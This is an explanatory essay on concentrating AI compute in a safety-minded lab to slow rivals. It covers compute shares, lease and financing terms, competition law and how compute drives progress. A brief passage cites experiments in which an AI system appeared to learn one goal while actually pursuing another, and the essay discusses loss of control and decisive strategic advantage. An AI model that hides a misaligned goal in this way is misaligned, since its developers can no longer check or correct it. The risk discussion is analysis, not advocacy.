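# Concentrating compute in a safety-minded AI lab to slow the race: the case for it, the case against it, and how it could still fail

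## What the proposal is and what it assumes

Compute consolidation is a proposed AI safety strategy in which an AI company that takes the dangers of its technology seriously gathers a far larger share of the world's AI computing power, alone or with like-minded companies. Rivals would have less computing power and would fall behind or progress more slowly. The company would use the time gained to make its systems safe before anyone builds a machine far more capable than people. The strategy appeals to people who think such a machine could kill or permanently disempower humanity, doubt that governments will step in early enough, and would rather see a careful company in the lead than a careless one.

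### What compute does

Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Compute is the only one of the three that a company can easily keep from others. Anyone who has a copy of an algorithm can make another, but while one company is using a chip no other company can, and the chip's owner can refuse to sell or rent it. A few firms also dominate several steps in making the best chips, so a buyer or government that wants to control the supply has only a few firms to deal with.

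AI companies use compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. In training, a model processes huge amounts of data and its internal numbers are adjusted to improve its performance. Experiments are smaller runs that show researchers which ideas deserve a large one. Inference is running a finished model, mostly to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest was spent finding out what works, so Epoch AI concludes that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat it for a fraction of the cost.

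How companies divide their compute shifts from year to year. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used at most 27% of it to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. More compute therefore lets a company try more ideas, train larger models, and serve more customers, whose payments buy more compute. Safety research uses the same chips as this other work.

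A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its median estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. None of the five is close to having a dominant share of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%, and the combined share of all five at probably less than half.

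### Why anyone wants more time

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The hard part is making it do so where they cannot check it. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez point to experiments by Lauro Langosco in which a system appeared to learn one goal but had learned another. Developers can notice such an error in a weak system and retrain it. They might not get the chance with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

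In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the simplest version of the argument for more time. At each stage, developers need enough time to make sure that the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity, and without it they fail. AI systems that do alignment research could shorten the wait, but they also need time. Carlsmith assumes that loss of control is a realistic danger. Someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to accept delay and will see compute consolidation only as a plan for a monopoly.

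The timing of a delay also matters. Larsen and colleagues prefer a year at the end, just before someone would deploy the dangerous system, because there will then be more alignment researchers, who will know what kind of system they have to align and will have capable AI assistants. Larsen and colleagues suggest that a year of research with such assistants might be worth five to ten of today's. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the reasons people give against slowing AI, that the best strategy may be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. Although this is an argument against slowing down now, it is also a fairly good argument for having a lead to use later.

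### Five premises and a side condition

A company's lead is how long its nearest rival, at its current pace, would take to reach the company's current capability. A company spends its lead when it slows or stops capability work while rivals catch up and uses that time for safety work. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The proposal depends on five claims, each of which matters only if the earlier ones hold.

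1. *A safety-minded lab can gather a dominant share of compute.* The test is whether it can find the money, the chips and the power, and whether competitors and governments would let it have them.
2. *This delays rivals or widens the lab's lead.* That turns on how far progress depends on compute rather than on ideas, and on how cheaply a follower can copy.
3. *A wider lead allows more care.* Here one has to ask whether developers with fewer and weaker rivals take fewer risks.
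4. *The lab will in fact spend its lead on safety.* The best evidence is what AI companies have done when caution cost them something.
5. *The time suffices to solve the problem.* The answer depends on how hard alignment is, and on whether developers could tell a real solution from an apparent one.

The proposal also assumes that the power the lab gathers will do no more harm than the danger it averts. Whether that holds depends on what the lab, or a government that seized it, could do with most of the world's compute, and on who could stop them. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard raised a smaller-scale version of this concern in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). He objected that Anthropic lets itself use its top model for frontier research while, as he puts it, promising to sabotage others who try. In his view, the frontier advances and the imbalance of power grows with it.

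The proposal depends on five claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three. That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because the fifth claim is a matter of degree. A few months may expose a fatal flaw even without producing a full solution, and Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference. But the estimate also doesn't account for how bad failure could be. If the lab gathers the compute and pulls ahead, but then doesn't use its lead to slow down, a single company would be racing towards superintelligence with more resources than any company had before. That could easily be worse than the race it replaced.

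### Being ahead, slowing down and slowing others

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rival. If it continues at full speed, its main achievement is to reach each dangerous level of capability first. If it stops capability work, it has six months before the rival catches up. If it works at half speed, it has twelve months, but only half of its people and chips are free for safety work. Both of the slower options give safety the equivalent of six months of the whole lab's effort, as long as progress is proportional to resources. Working at half speed still has the advantage of more time if the bottleneck is research that has to happen in sequence, and Larsen and colleagues think this is possible. Carlsmith uses a separate term, dropping out of the race, for a lab that keeps waiting after its rival has passed it.

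Now suppose a chip shortage halves the rival's speed. The rival then takes twelve months to close the same gap, so the lab can put in twice as much effort before the rival catches up. Compute consolidation has this advantage over an ordinary lead, but slowing the rival does not slow the lab.

Carlsmith uses an example with two countries and made-up odds to show how much depends on slowing down. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the competitor does, it is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. With odds like these, replacing a careless winner with a careful one lowers the risk by ten percentage points, and going slowly lowers it by another forty. A safety-minded lab that wins the race but never slows down lowers the risk by only ten points.

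### Four arrangements that people confuse

The simplest form of consolidation is for one company to outbid the others for compute. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. The deal gave one frontier developer the use of another's chips without requiring anyone to agree about safety. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year and treats the deal as part of a scramble to meet demand.

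Several companies could instead pool their compute in one project. Sastry and colleagues include a joint AI "megaproject" among the policies they examine. Pooling would end the rivalry among the members but not with outsiders. The members would also have to agree on who could order a halt.

A government could also force consolidation by law. Governments already restrict access to chips. In October 2022, the United States barred the sale of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations. Those rules favoured a country's whole industry, whereas a forced merger would favour one project and would probably give officials final authority over it. Whether the project used its lead to slow down would then depend as much on the government as on the lab.

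Compute consolidation differs from an agreement that slows everyone, in which all parties might, for example, accept a ceiling on training but keep their chips. Under such an agreement, no lab needs to dominate and nobody has to trust a single leader's restraint, but the parties need a way to detect cheating. Carlsmith expects this kind of collective restraint to push towards centralised power, because someone has to enforce it. He thinks burning a lead has the advantage that one cautious actor can do it alone, with less of that push. Compute consolidation loses much of this advantage because it gets the lead by centralising.

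### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the concepts. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making body at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Its great merit would be that it could solve global coordination problems, including arms races. Its great danger is that a bad singleton would escape the usual correctives, because it would have no neighbours to lose people to, fall behind or copy, as a badly run state does. Bostrom already thought that a singleton could arise if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and used it to stop others from catching up.

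In *Superintelligence* (2014) he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the level required changes over time, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) presented the concept to an online reading group, where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a firm would get that far without a very abrupt jump in capability. The discussion had started from a team with a billion-dollar budget, and he pointed out that even a 10,000-fold rise in its productivity would give it only a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with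 seizing theirs. Larger budgets have since weakened the first half of that argument, but not the point about confiscation. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute alone in 2026, and a 200-fold rise from there would reach the same absolute output.

Compute consolidation requires only a lead long enough to do the safety work, not a decisive strategic advantage. But nobody knows how long that lead must be, and a lead of several years might give the lab a decisive strategic advantage whether or not it wanted one.

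The proposal also grew out of a 2022 debate over "buying time". Larsen and colleagues proposed that 40% to 60% of alignment researchers should work on delaying advanced AI and making AI companies more cautious, up from the 20% or so they thought were doing this. Their main reason was that a delay gives every researcher more time. If advanced AI is ten years away, one researcher can contribute ten years of work before it arrives. Someone who delays it by twelve days gives a field of 300 researchers about ten more years of work in total. Their own rough estimate was more modest, at 1.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted research for each hour spent buying time.

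Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the advice would make the world a lot worse if more people followed it. He argued that telling people how powerful AI will become mostly makes them want to take part in building it, and that researchers who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped those companies build faster. He also feared that a community devoted to political persuasion would stop thinking clearly. He was disputing whether efforts to buy time work, not whether more time would be valuable.

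Larsen thought the strongest objection was that a campaign for caution may slow the careful developers, who are the most open to persuasion, and let someone worse take the lead. Compute consolidation is one way to avoid this, because it is meant to slow the other developers instead. But the 2022 post could treat OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others as one comparatively careful group, with a lead of more than six months over everybody else. Those companies are now one another's chief rivals, so anyone who wants to concentrate compute in a safety-minded lab has to say which one.

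## How a lab could concentrate compute, and what limits it

### Who owns compute and who uses it

A lab can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, which buy the chips and install them in data centres. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, and Meta about a tenth.

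The table below gives Epoch AI's estimate of each frontier developer's compute, and that estimate as a share of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. The world total was about 16 million H100-equivalents if new chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
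| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

Even OpenAI would have to multiply its share by three to five to reach half of the total. But both OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

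In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with a combined 20% of world compute, and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. But the two companies are rivals, and neither can restrain the other. If Anthropic alone started from 7% and its share grew at the same rate, it would need nearly seven years to reach half of world compute. If its share doubled each year, it would need just under three. Anyone who expects superintelligence before the early 2030s therefore can't rely on the present trend to put a careful lab in charge of most compute.

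Anthropic still spends much less than the companies it rents from. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the large cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Anthropic's spending in its latest quarter, annualized, is about $40 billion, or 6% of that. The figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's is mostly a year's rent, while the cloud companies are buying equipment and buildings that last for years, some of them for purposes other than AI.

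Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If its owner spreads the building cost over five years, a year's use costs about $8.5 billion before interest and profit. At that price, $40 billion a year pays for at most about 4.7 gigawatts, which would cost nearly $180 billion to build. The 6% therefore understates how much hardware Anthropic can use, though Anthropic built up that capacity over several years and the companies it rents from are adding far more each year.

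### Outbidding rivals

The most obvious way for a lab to gather compute is to sign long leases and purchase contracts. It needs a willing seller and usually a willing lender, but not its rivals' permission. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic doing this. By November 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for a public share sale listed $900.9 billion in commitments running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year from 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

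Published totals differ because the deals keep growing and because some counts include spending ceilings while others include only firm obligations. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic could in principle leave some of those chips idle to keep them from rivals, but it would still have to pay for them.

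Whether leasing compute leaves less for rivals depends on how quickly suppliers can add more. Next year's chip output is hard to change now, and data centres take time to build. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Over roughly that period, many of the chips that go to Anthropic are unavailable to OpenAI or Google. Prices are evidence of this. An hour's use of an AI chip cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. Over a longer period, the same contracts pay for chips and data centres that would not otherwise exist, so they add to the buyer's compute without reducing anyone else's.

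Renting a competitor's data centre might seem a surer way to take compute from it. The best test of this is Anthropic's May 2026 agreement to lease Colossus 1, in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. In H100-equivalents, that was about half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

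SpaceXAI probably lost much less than half of its useful compute. Musk wrote that he was comfortable with the lease because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2. SpaceX described the deal in its prospectus as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Bloomberg found another reason, which is that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

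The rent also strengthens SpaceX. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September and that Musk would be surprised if it had brought less than 13 gigawatts online by the end of 2027. Some of that will go to tenants, and Musk says Anthropic will most likely want another 10 gigawatts, although Anthropic has announced no such order. SpaceX can train its own models on any capacity it keeps or takes back from tenants.

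According to a post by Musk that Willison reproduces, SpaceX can take its chips back if Anthropic's AI does something harmful to humanity. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the press release didn't include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

SpaceX may not need that condition, because the published terms let either side leave without giving a reason. The original deal ran until May 2029 but could be cancelled on 90 days' notice. According to Gizmodo, Musk called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had wanted the short term. The companies later enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, and postponed the earliest date for giving notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that either side could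 leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

If Anthropic pulled ahead in 2027 and stopped capability work to concentrate on safety, the company renting it chips, which also trains frontier models, could give notice and take them back three months later. Anthropic would lose some of the compute it needed for safety research, and a rival would gain it.

### Exclusive contracts

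A lab could instead pay a chip maker or cloud company to serve nobody else. This would take compute from rivals directly, at least until they found another supplier. The supplier would want a very high price, because it would be giving up its other customers and depending on one young company for its income.

Suppliers have shown little sign of wanting to concentrate compute in one lab. In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's capacity, and Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon had signed a deal with OpenAI two months earlier. Google also supplies both labs while competing with them.

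The newer lenders are also backing more than one lab. The chip designer Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have set up a scheme to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by 2028, naming both Anthropic and OpenAI as intended users.

### Mergers and pools

A lab that buys a rival gets its staff, research and chip contracts, and has one fewer competitor. The purchase needs the consent of the rival's owners and of the competition authorities. Three of the five frontier developers belong to larger companies (Google, Meta and SpaceX), which would have to agree to sell their labs and might keep the chips. A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic is easier to imagine, but together they used only 18% to 24% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

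Google set a partial precedent when it bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The writer Scott Alexander has speculated that DeepMind once hoped to bring all the AI talent together under safety-conscious leaders, who could then check their work without being in a race. Other people still started OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Buying today's rivals does not prevent new ones from forming unless the buyer also controls something the newcomers need.

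Pooling compute requires the consent of every member, and perhaps of the cloud companies whose contracts limit who can use the hardware. It doesn't reduce the number of chips outsiders have. OpenAI made a one-sided commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI and to assist it instead.

The five frontier developers would have 38% to 51% of the world's compute if they pooled everything in the table, and the five big owners would have about 71% if they did the same. A clear majority therefore requires the cloud companies as well as the labs. But the cloud companies have much less reason to join, since most of them make money by selling compute to anyone who can pay.

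### Transfer by a government

A government with the legal power can move compute without the owners' consent. This would be the fastest way to take chips from rivals. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, includes a forced transfer to a leading lab.

To concentrate compute, the US government would most likely use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president prioritise defence orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and no court has decided whether they allow the president to transfer one AI company's data centres to another. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could remove both obstacles for chips on American soil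 by passing a new law and providing enough money, but it would have no such power over chips in China.

A lab hoping for such a transfer would have to persuade officials to choose it. They might prefer the most capable lab or the most obedient one, and neither is necessarily the most careful.

### Landlords, lenders and new supply

The private routes all leave a lab dependent on companies with other interests. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic and also sell their own AI models. They can refuse a new contract, raise its price or keep more chips for themselves. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus sets out a plan, called Anthropic Direct, to reduce the company's dependence on suppliers that are also competitors. Under the plan, Anthropic will lease chips itself and place them in dedicated data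 centres that partners operate for it.

This gives Anthropic more control, but its competitors still have claims on some of the hardware. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how that hardware is financed. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the losses on most of that debt, and it can take over the lease or have the chips sold. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf, and Google has guaranteed part of the rent. At one of those sites, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. So if Anthropic ran short of money, some of its compute could pass to Google, a direct rival.

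Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, and the evidence for this is good. Anthropic announced the project behind these loans when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and investors lent $4.5 billion of the money without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest. But they were lending against rapidly growing sales, which a lab that planned to withdraw from the race and devote most of its chips to safety research probably could not offer.

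Some of Anthropic's contracts already cost it more if sales are slow. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes to cover lease payments. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into Anthropic shares at a 15% discount. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue.

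Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it raised about $81.3 billion more when it listed its shares in November, so it could survive a short pause. For a longer one, it would need either lenders who had accepted the pause in advance or a large reserve set aside for it. Ordinary shareholders, who bought into one of the fastest-growing companies in history, might also object.

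Higher prices also encourage everyone else to build. The large cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A lab that tries to corner the market pays more for its own chips and gives suppliers a reason to make more for its rivals. It then has to keep outbidding those rivals for each new batch, and each successful bid raises its costs.

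This response has limits. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI expected the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. If these companies can't keep raising their spending, the supply of compute will grow more slowly, and a lab will find it easier to take chips from a rival by outbidding it. So an attempt to corner compute might work better in 2029 than in 2026, if the lab has the money by then and superintelligence hasn't already arrived.

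These facts make it plausible that one lab could use a fifth or a quarter of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade. It seems unable to get secure control of a majority without help from the cloud companies or a government. The lab may not need a majority to gain some time, but it would need enough to outweigh what its rivals could still buy.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law restricts companies that act together much more than a company that acts alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers and asset purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and companies must notify the authorities of large deals before completing them.

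A lab breaks none of these rules by renting many chips that it intends to use. To violate Section 2, a company must have monopoly power and have gained or kept it by excluding rivals, not just by having a better product or judgement. Courts seldom find monopoly power when a company's market share is below half, so today's labs, each with about 15% of compute or less, are far from having it.

Cornering an input can still be illegal. In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of three cigarette makers, partly on evidence that they had bought cheap tobacco they didn't use to keep it from makers of cheaper brands. A lab that leased chips and left them idle to keep them from rivals would be doing something similar. But *Weyerhaeuser* (2007), a case about a timber company accused of bidding up the price of logs, set a high standard for claims that a buyer harmed a rival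 just by paying too much. The rival has to show that the bidding made the buyer sell its own product below cost, and that the buyer was likely to recover the losses later.

A safety-minded lab that had publicly explained its plan to hold competitors back would be unusually exposed to a claim of attempted monopolisation. The plaintiff in such a case must prove that the company intended to monopolise and had a dangerous probability of success. Most companies avoid writing down such intentions, but this lab would have supplied much of the evidence itself. Its legal risk would also grow as the plan came closer to working, because the probability of success would be easier to prove.

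Mergers face an earlier test. In *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court presumed a merger unlawful because the combined bank would have had at least 30% of its market. Authorities would probably measure AI companies by sales rather than chips, and could define the market in several ways. But if they counted only the compute of the five frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI together would have 48%. The Court also held that a merger that harms competition is unlawful even if it benefits society on balance, so such a merger would be hard to defend by arguing that it reduces extinction risk.

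Agreements to slow down are riskier still. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), an association forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1969 the American government sued the big carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the case was settled. AI companies would say that slower progress protects the public in their case, whereas it harmed the public in the carmakers' case, but *Professional Engineers* suggests that this difference would not help them much.

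European Union law is similar but leaves somewhat more room for agreements. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and expressly covers those that limit "technical development" or investment. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding to avoid competing on cleaner diesel technology. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Common safety tests might meet those conditions, but a shared ceiling on capability would be less likely to.

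Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and European courts presume that a company is dominant once it has about half of a market. Safety has failed as a defence here too. Hilti, which makes nail guns, tried to keep competitors' nails out of its tools, arguing that they were dangerous. In 1991 the court ruled that enforcing safety laws is the job of public authorities, and that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers unsafe. A lab that kept compute from other labs because it thought them reckless would be making nearly the same argument as Hilti. The EU can also block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition.

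Companies can lawfully slow down in several ways. A company may do so alone. Companies may jointly lobby for a law that slows everyone, since American courts protect such lobbying, and Congress may exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence if they join a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored under the Act's rules. The law is thus more permissive towards a single lab that gets ahead by spending more than towards rivals that agree among themselves to be careful. Someone who worries about both the race and the concentration of power might want the law to be more permissive towards the agreement instead.

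The AI market may become concentrated even if nobody plans it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a lot and serving each extra customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Scarce compute, data and talent also make it hard for newcomers to enter. Three years later, at least five well-funded developers remain, and Anthropic has grown enormously after starting behind OpenAI. The market is concentrated, but the leader's position has been much less secure than the theory might suggest.

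Vipra and Korinek accept that a dominant producer might take more account of safety risks, because competition can push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. They still want authorities to keep the market open to new companies, and they suggest regulating the leading producers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on safety, prices and equal access. A government that followed this advice might accept a dominant lab but would not let it cut off its rivals.

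### Merging with rivals and merging with suppliers

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that two kinds of merger have opposite effects on the ability to slow AI. A horizontal merger, in which a company joins with a competitor, leaves fewer participants in the race, and a single safety-conscious leader with a clear lead can move cautiously. A vertical merger, in which a company joins with a supplier or customer, makes the company less dependent on others, so fewer outsiders can slow it down.

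AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary industry in which five companies each have a monopoly on one stage: making the chips, maintaining the operating systems, collecting the data, training the basic models, and adapting those models. If any of the five becomes alarmed, it can make progress harder for the rest, because they can't turn to a competitor. If all five merge, everything depends on whether the merged company is cautious. Competition law usually treats horizontal mergers as more suspect than vertical ones. AI Impacts thinks this makes sense when faster progress is good, but not when the technology could destroy humanity.

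The real industry is very different. Several large companies sell cloud computing, so a lab refused by one can go to another. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains frontier models, which gives it much of the independence that AI Impacts worries about. A company that controls one stage may also be less cautious than the lab it could stop.

Compute consolidation can be horizontal, vertical or both. A merger between Anthropic and OpenAI would be horizontal. Buying data centres or a chip maker would be vertical, and Anthropic Direct is a partial move that way. Vertical integration makes it harder for a competitor to interrupt a careful lab's safety work, but also harder for anyone to stop a lab that turns out not to be careful. Vipra and Korinek worry instead that vertical integration could let a dominant AI company extend its power into other markets.

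The Colossus 1 lease shows how hard it is to keep an outside check on a lab while leaving it free to be cautious. SpaceX can end the lease on 90 days' notice, which is the kind of check AI Impacts wants to preserve. If Anthropic became reckless, SpaceX could take away a large block of its compute. But SpaceX also profits when its own AI division catches up, and it could use the same right against Anthropic for being too cautious.

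## How much time concentrated compute would buy

The best-known argument that a lead makes AI development safer comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays predicting superintelligence by the end of the decade, he argued that the United States needs a "healthy lead" over China. In his view, a country that is one or two years ahead can give up part of its lead to do extra alignment work during the most dangerous period, while one that is only a month or two ahead has to rush. Aschenbrenner was writing about nations, and he expected the American government to take charge. Compute consolidation applies the same reasoning to a company, some of whose closest rivals are in the same city.

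He explains why a longer lead would be useful, but not how many months a company gains by taking chips from its rivals. That depends on how much losing compute slows the rivals down, and on how much of the leader's work they can get without using any compute.

### How compute speeds up progress

A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model, run more experiments or run more AI systems as researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how these uses are connected. A model's capability depends on training compute and on algorithmic efficiency. The higher the efficiency, the less compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Researchers improve efficiency by finding better algorithms, and they need compute to test their ideas. Better models then help with the research for the next ones.

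Better algorithms can make up for a lot of missing training compute. Between 2019 and 2026, they cut the compute needed to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that lost half its training compute would make up the loss in about nine months. But its researchers would have to keep finding improvements as fast as before, and they probably couldn't if they had also lost half the compute for their experiments.

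Once AI systems do the research, compute also limits how many researchers a lab has. The number it can run at once is its inference compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, divided by the compute each one needs. A lab with half the chips needs algorithms twice as efficient to run the same number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only this use of compute and warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could also hold back progress. A thousand AI researchers may not achieve much more than a hundred if they have no chips to test their ideas on.

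### How much a developer slows down with less compute

In a simple model, a developer's speed is proportional to its compute raised to a power, *a*. Halving its compute would reduce its speed to 50% of the original if *a* is 1, 71% if *a* is 0.5, and 84% if *a* is 0.25, so consolidation would gain much more time when *a* is high.

The evidence for any particular value is thin. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Tadepalli (2026) adopts it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* as one way to express the idea that researchers and compute need each other. In this model, a lab that keeps its staff but loses half its research compute works at 73% of its former speed, which is very close to the result for *a* = 0.5.

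If AI systems do all the research, the labour also runs on chips. Halving a lab's compute then halves both inputs, so Greenblatt's equation gives half the speed, or *a* = 1. By this reasoning, taking compute from rivals should slow them more as they automate, because they can no longer rely on human researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers can make up for missing compute. They collected estimates of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely replace the other, and when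 it is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu's simplest estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. But models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed far more compute in 2024 than in 2014. When they allowed for this, the elasticity fell to about zero. If this estimate is right, a lab that hired more researchers without running more large experiments would not make faster progress.

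Both results come from the same 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every lab and in every year. This conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong.

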